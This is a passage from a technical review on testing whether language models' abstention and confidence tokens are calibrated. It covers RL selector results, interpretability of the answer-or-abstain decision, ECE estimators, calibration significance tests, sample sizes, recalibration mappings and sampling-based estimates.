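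On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors, and its lead held in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the original model's decisions, but no variant reached the filter's score. The differences among the variants were inconclusive because their direction changed between training runs.

The selector's advantage came from better estimates. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.852, versus 0.779 for the filter, and its Brier score was 0.154, versus 0.189. Raising the threshold τ from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the share of questions the selector answered from about 41% to 21%, but lowered the best reinforcement learning variant's share by only two points. The share also changed by two points for a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

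Terven and colleagues identify one reason the threshold can be hard to learn. Their training compares several sampled responses to each question and reinforces those with higher rewards than the others. If every response is an answer, raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.2, and the differences between them stay the same. The threshold affects training only if some responses abstain. With one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's reward is higher than the average of the other three by 0.32 at τ = 0.65 and by 0.52 at τ = 0.85. If a model rarely abstains at the start, few of its comparisons will include this difference.

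On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, every method did worse than always abstaining. The calibration came from TriviaQA and didn't carry over. Moon found a similar problem. A threshold on calibrated estimates worked well when the calibration data resembled the test questions, but at 0.75 it scored below always abstaining when Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA.

Grading also affected the NQ-Open result. Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it exactly matched a listed answer, and a partial manual review found 19 correct NQ-Open answers that this method had rejected. Correcting those grades brought the selector's score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering helped.

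### Inside the decision

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that drive its decision to answer or abstain. They started from the margin between the best answering token and the best abstention token. Each attention head and feed-forward layer in a transformer adds to the final hidden state, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions.

To find the parts that matter, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates to open, and in another they pushed them all to close. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the push to close count as commitment-promoting, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open count as abstention-promoting. Across ten models, a median of 5.2% of parts fell into one of these groups.

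The parts of a model that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Even when a model abstained, the margin first moved towards answering and turned back only in about the last fifth of the layers. When models answered unanswerable questions, this late shift was too weak to make them abstain.

Interventions partly confirmed these roles. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the commitment-promoting parts unexpectedly made the models answer more often and made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These parts therefore seem to help tell the two kinds of question apart.

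The separate contributions contain information that the output probabilities lose. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to use them to choose between answering and abstaining. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. An equally large set of randomly chosen parts gave only 69.4%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. All the tests concern questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, but a model can also be wrong about questions that it should attempt.

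## Tests that would establish calibration

Most of the studies above either counted how often a special token appeared or measured how well it ranked questions. Neither result can show that the token's probability matches an error rate. To show that, testers must grade an answer to every question, including those on which the model would abstain, and decide before seeing the results how large a gap between probability and error rate is acceptable.

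### Decisions to make in advance

The tester has to choose which of a model's several probabilities to test. For an abstention token, a natural choice is its probability at the first position of the answer, at temperature 1 and with no tokens filtered out.

A test also needs to define what counts as an error. Greedy and sampled answers can have different error rates, and a token's probability can't match both. For a don't-know output, an error could mean that the current answer is wrong or that another computing step would improve it.

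In a long answer, a given token has a probability at every step, so the tester needs a rule for which one counts, such as the first, the highest or the last. A tester who tries all of them and reports the best match will make almost any token look better calibrated than it is.

### Collecting the data

The tester first gives the model every question with the special token available and records the token's probability, even when the model goes on to answer. The tester then blocks the token, so the model has to answer every question, and grades the answers. A confidence token does not need to be blocked, because it comes after the answer.

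Some benchmarks fill in the missing answers instead. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on four-option questions, counts a refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that mostly refuse difficult questions look better. Unlike blocking the refusal token, however, this method adds answers the model never gave, and those answers are perfectly calibrated on average because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

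The tester can now plot the abstention probability against the forced-answer error rate. The table shows a made-up result for 5,000 questions.

| Average abstention probability | Questions | Wrong when forced to answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |
| 80% | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% |

The token's abstention probabilities are too extreme. They are 7 points too low in the top row and 9 points too high in the bottom row. These errors largely cancel in the averages over all questions, so the token would look well calibrated if we compared only the average abstention probability (33.5%) with the overall error rate (34.4%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.051.

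When a model can abstain, the answers it does give need a separate test, because abstention can leave them underconfident even if the full set of answers was calibrated. The tester compares answer probabilities with accuracy on only the questions the model answered. This comparison is worth making with both the raw answer probabilities and probabilities rescaled to exclude the abstention token.

### Two opposite errors in binned ECE

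Binning can hide miscalibration. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the binned calibration error is never larger than the true one, because overconfidence in one part of a bin can cancel underconfidence in another. For any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49. In practice, an image classifier's calibration error measured about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

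Chance has the opposite effect. Even a perfectly calibrated token will have some gap in each bin, and ECE counts every gap as positive. For n questions with a true error rate of p, the expected gap is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured expected calibration error (ECE) above zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If every bin held 100 questions answered with 50% confidence, the standard error in each bin would be 0.05 and the ECE would be about 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. With 1,000 questions per bin, the ECE would be about 0.013.

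Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer questions in each. If the tester splits bins of 100 into bins of 25, the gap expected from chance alone doubles to 0.08.

### Debiased and smooth estimates

An estimator from weather forecasting subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. It works with squared gaps:

squared error = Σ (share of questions in bin) × [gap² − e(1 − e)/(n − 1)]

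Here e is the observed error rate in the bin and n is the number of questions in it. Suppose the token's probability is 50% on 100 questions and the model gets 55 of them wrong. The squared gap is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the correction is 0.55 × 0.45 / 99 = 0.0025. The debiased estimate is zero, because chance typically produces a gap of about five points in a bin this small. With 60 wrong answers, the estimate is 0.0076, which corresponds to a gap of about 8.7 points. The estimate can be negative, which lets it average zero when the token is calibrated.

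Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers this estimator requires grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number required by the uncorrected version grows in proportion to the number of bins. Neither version can detect calibration errors that cancel out within a bin.

Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average. At each probability level, it averages the differences between outcome and probability across all questions, giving the most weight to questions with probabilities near that level. It then averages the absolute values of these averages. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), one version sets the width of the averaging window equal to the calibration error, so the tester doesn't have to choose it. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel within the window.

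Smooth ECE has no term for resolution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that smooth ECE plots made it hard to compare two recalibration methods that differed in resolution. The Brier decomposition separates miscalibration from resolution, but it's exact only if all the scores in a bin are equal. In Xi and colleagues' tests, the three parts combined matched the full Brier score to within 0.001 for their probe, whose scores were tightly clustered within bins, but were off by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence.

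### Tests of perfect calibration

A significance test asks whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce if the token were perfectly calibrated. Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, uses the Brier score. Let pᵢ be the token's probability on question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the forced answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The test statistic is

Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

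For a calibrated token, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If the token's probability is 80% on each of 1,000 questions and 770 of the forced answers are wrong, Z is 18/7.6 = 2.4, so the test rejects calibration.

This test can miss miscalibration in two ways. It gives zero weight to questions where the token's probability is 50%. Errors can also cancel across the whole range, since, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes, the test assesses calibration only globally. Suppose the token's probability is 20% on half of the questions and 80% on the other half, but the token is correct only 10% and 70% of the time, respectively. Every probability is ten points too high, but the two halves have opposite effects on Z, so its numerator averages zero.

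Kernel tests compare questions in pairs. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, developed them for predictions over many classes. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, their estimate is the average over all pairs of

(yᵢ − pᵢ)(yⱼ − pⱼ) × k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The kernel k is close to 1 if the two probabilities are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. If two questions both have an abstention probability of 70% and the true error rate is also 70%, the product averages zero. If the true error rate is 50%, the product averages 0.2² = 0.04, the square of the gap. The test can therefore detect miscalibration without bins. With a suitable kernel, the true value of this measure is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

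A kernel calibration error of 0.04 is hard to interpret on its own because its size depends on the kernel. Widmann and colleagues therefore convert it into a p-value, the probability that a calibrated model would score at least as high by chance. Their upper limits on the p-value hold for any distribution of data but are usually loose, so the test can miss miscalibration.

In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) still use bins but vary how many. Their test computes a debiased squared error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if any of the results is too large. It uses a stricter threshold for each result to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. They recommend setting the thresholds by simulating outcomes as if the model's probabilities were correct and recording how large the statistic becomes by chance.

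Their theory also shows that the number of bins should grow with the number of answers, n. If the gap changes only gradually with the probability, the best number of bins grows roughly as n^0.4, which gives about 39 bins for 10,000 answers, compared with the customary 15. If the gap can change arbitrarily fast, no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite sample.

Lee and colleagues tested three image classifiers, each recalibrated with five methods, and rejected the hypothesis that the classifier was calibrated in 13 of the 15 cases. A low ECE did not reliably predict a pass. One recalibrated classifier failed with an ECE of 0.62%, while another passed with 1.13%.

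### From a passed test to a stated tolerance

A model can pass a significance test for calibration because there is too little data. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to its answers on 100 questions, but its true accuracy is 75%. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues warn that failing to reject calibration doesn't mean accepting it, although they label such models "accept" in their results table.

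Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million questions where the model gives its answer a probability of 50%, a test would almost certainly reject a token's probabilities as miscalibrated over a gap of 0.2 percentage points, which few users would care about.

A calibration test should state a tolerance and require evidence that the gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy is smaller. With a tolerance of 5 points, tokens given 80% probability pass only if the whole confidence interval for their accuracy lies between 75% and 85%.

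| Questions at 80% | Wrong answers | 95% interval for the error rate | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 71% to 87% | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 1,580 | 77.2% to 80.8% | Yes |

The observed error rate is 79% in both rows, but only the larger sample rules out a gap of more than 5 points. A tester who checks ten bins should use wider intervals, such as 99.5% instead of 95%, to keep the overall chance of a mistake at 5%. The 99.5% interval in the second row runs from 76.4% to 81.6%, so the token still passes.

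Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) offer a version of this without bins in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*. They draw a confidence band around the whole curve of event frequency against probability. The band is valid for any sample size if the true frequency never falls as the probability rises. If the band stays within the tolerance everywhere, the tester can conclude that the probabilities are calibrated well enough.

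The tester can also put an upper limit on the average error over all questions. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, start from a debiased estimate T of the squared error. The upper end of their 95% interval for the unsquared error is

√(T + 1.96σ/√n)

Here T counts as zero if it is negative, σ is the estimated spread of T before scaling by sample size, and n is the number of answers. A value below the tolerance is evidence of adequate calibration. Sun and colleagues also suggest a weaker use, in which a provider could argue that its model can't be distinguished from a calibrated one if the interval includes zero, though this argument is easiest to make with very little data.

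The method assumes that the probabilities are spread over the whole range from 0% to 100%. A special token trained to make a decision may break this assumption, because nearly all its probabilities can be close to 0% or 100%.

Many researchers compute such intervals with the bootstrap, which recomputes the measure on random resamples of the data. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), for example, uses 2,000 resamples. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true calibration error less often than they should have, especially when that error was small, which is the case that matters most for a claim of good calibration.

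Some guarantees are too loose to be practical. *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021) gives an upper limit on the true calibration error, equal to the measured ECE plus a margin that depends on the number of bins and answers. With ten bins, 10,000 answers and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.30. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 350,000 answers.

A model can also meet a limit on average error while being far off on a few questions. If the token probability is off by 40 percentage points on 1% of questions and exact on the rest, the root-mean-square gap is √(0.01 × 0.4²) = 0.04, or 4 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points.

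### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed in a bin depends on the probability p and on the smallest gap the tester wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level that detects a real gap 80% of the time, it is roughly

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / gap²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Token's probability | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
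|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,910 | 780 | 200 |
| 80% | 3,140 | 500 | 130 |
| 90% | 1,770 | 280 | 70 |

Detecting a 5-point gap between accuracy and a token probability of 80% takes about 500 questions in that bin alone. Showing that the gap is below 5 points takes more. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the gap falls within that tolerance, a test needs about 670 questions if the model is perfectly calibrated at 80%, and about 1,400 if the true gap is 2 points.

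These numbers are per bin, and questions rarely spread evenly over bins. If only 2% of questions have an abstention probability near 80%, the tester needs 25,000 questions to get 500 in that bin. Near-duplicate questions also add less information, because the model tends to get them all right or all wrong together.

### What ranking measures show

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how a model's accuracy on the questions it answers changes as it answers fewer of them. AUROC, applied to an abstention token, compares the token's probabilities on wrong and right forced answers. Both measures show whether the token helps identify wrong answers, and the curve also gives the accuracy to expect at a chosen coverage on similar questions. Neither can show calibration, because both depend only on the order of the probabilities, as do the rank correlations in *Catch Your Breath*.

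### Turning a ranking into an error rate

Token probabilities that don't match error rates can still be useful if they rank answers well by how likely they are to be wrong, because a tester can map the probabilities to error rates. The tester needs one set of graded questions to fit the mapping and another to test it.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T. It divides the log odds of a yes-or-no probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T and converts the result back into a probability. The tester chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the fitting set. Temperature scaling can't raise a probability of 50% or less above 50%. The cap in IDK-tuning keeps the probability of [IDK] at or below 50% in the ideal case, so temperature scaling couldn't map it to an error rate of 80%. Platt scaling could, because it also adds a constant to the log odds.

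Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never rises as token probability increases. Among the mappings from token probability to error rate that meet this condition, it finds the one that best fits the observed errors.

| Token's probability | Observed error rate | Mapped error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 9% | 60% | 60% |

The error rates of the 2% and 5% groups are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average. The mapping then no longer distinguishes these groups, which can reduce resolution.

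If new questions with a token probability of 9% also have an error rate of about 60%, the mapped score is calibrated at that value, but the raw token probability is still off by 51 points. It would therefore be wrong to say that the token is calibrated, and a report should name the mapping as part of the system.

The mapped score also needs the full test, because recalibration can leave some error. Kumar and colleagues found that Platt and temperature scaling leave models less calibrated than earlier work had reported. These methods output a continuous range of values, so binning can hide part of their error. Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a smooth mapping first, then replacing its outputs in each bin with their average. The final score takes only a few distinct values, so errors can't cancel inside a bin and the tester can measure the true error. On one set of photographs, with 100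 bins, this method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

### Calibration at the moment of abstaining

A model that reasons at length could abstain at any step. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues studied this in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), using two small open models on maths problems. In their theory, the model has an abstention token with a fixed reward and should abstain once the expected value of continuing falls below that reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected value is the chance of eventually being right.

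Their experiments use a probe instead of the token's own probability. The probe is a small network that estimates from the hidden state, after each token, whether the final answer will be right. The software stops the model when the estimate drops below a threshold. The researchers also had the completed solutions, so they could check whether each stopped attempt would have succeeded.

The probe ranked attempts well. Phi-3 solved only 16% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. When the software stopped the 90% of attempts that the probe rated lowest, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Squaring all the probe's estimates, or taking their square roots, left these results unchanged.

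The estimates were less reliable as probabilities, showing "some miscalibration across all settings" at the moment of abstaining. Davidov and colleagues plot this miscalibration but don't quantify it in the text. They use isotonic regression to estimate the true chance of success at each threshold. The study doesn't test whether a special token's own probability is calibrated.

A stopping rule can cause miscalibration even if the estimates are calibrated at every step. Suppose that half of all attempts will succeed, and that a probe checks each attempt three times, with independent errors. On attempts that will succeed, it estimates an 80% chance of success four times out of five and a 20% chance otherwise. On attempts that will fail, these frequencies are reversed. At any single check, 20% of the attempts with an estimate of 20% succeed, so the probe is calibrated.

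If the software stops each attempt at its first estimate of 20%, it stops 99% of the attempts that would fail, but also 49% of those that would succeed, because they have three chances to get a low estimate by accident. About 33% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded, although the estimate was 20%. The same can happen with any token that the model may emit at many steps, so the token's calibration needs a separate test at the step where the model stops.

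### Topics, difficulty and unfamiliar data

A token's probability can match the model's overall error rate without matching its error rate on any topic. Suppose the probability is 20% on every question, and the model is wrong on 10% of the maths questions and 30% of an equal number of history questions. The overall error rate is also 20%, but the probability is off by 10 percentage points on each topic. The tester should therefore repeat the analysis for each topic and level of difficulty.

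Testers have to measure difficulty using something other than the answers under test, such as other models' error rates. If they defined hard questions as those the model got wrong, the error rate on those questions would be 100% by definition, and even a perfectly calibrated model would seem far too confident on them.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated token has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Testing each group at the 0.25% level lowers that chance to about 5%.

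Unfamiliar data are a harder test, particularly for a mapped score. In the earlier calculation for IDK-tuning, an [IDK] probability of 10% could correspond to an error rate of 40% or 25%. If the fitting set contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, isotonic regression maps 10% to 32.5%. On new data containing only questions with the 40% error rate, the mapped score is 7.5 percentage points too low, even though the model hasn't changed.

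Rankings may carry over to new data better than probabilities do. When Davidov and colleagues trained their probe on the easier GSM8K problems, it picked out good attempts on OlympiadBench almost as well as a probe trained on OlympiadBench. But one of their models was wrong on 12% of GSM8K problems and 57% of OlympiadBench problems, so a mapping from scores to probabilities fitted on GSM8K could still be far off on OlympiadBench. Testing the mapping on a fresh set of marked questions from the new source would show whether it is. If so, the same questions would be enough to refit a simple mapping, since it has few parameters and needs little data.

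### When the provider hides token probabilities

Some providers return only text. The tester can then ask each question k times and use the share of abstentions as an estimate of the token's probability p. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/k)

Estimating a probability of 30% by sampling gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points with 50 draws and 1.4 points with 1,000. Small probabilities are especially hard to measure. If the true probability of abstention is 1%, 50 draws will contain no abstentions about 61% of the time.

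These sampling errors can make a calibrated token look miscalibrated. Suppose the token's probability and the error rate are both 30% on every question. With 50 draws per question, the measured shares mostly range from 17% to 43%, but the error rate is 30% whatever the measured share. The plot is therefore a flat line instead of a diagonal, and the ECE is about 0.05 with narrow bins.

The tester can fix this by splitting the draws, using 25 to sort the questions into bins and the other 25 to measure the average probability in each bin. Because the two sets of draws are independent, chance errors in the sorting don't affect the measurement. In the example, the average probability in every bin would be close to 30%, which matches the error rate.

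Repeated sampling can also supply the forced answers. If the model can abstain only by producing a specific first token, blocking that token scales up the probabilities of all other first tokens by the same factor. The draws that don't abstain therefore have the same distribution as answers sampled with the token blocked. This works on any question the model sometimes answers, but if it abstains 98% of the time, only about one draw in 50 yields an answer.

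The shares reflect the provider's whole system, including its temperature and any filtering of unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, every draw would normally be the same, so a token's share would be 0% or 100% regardless of its probability.
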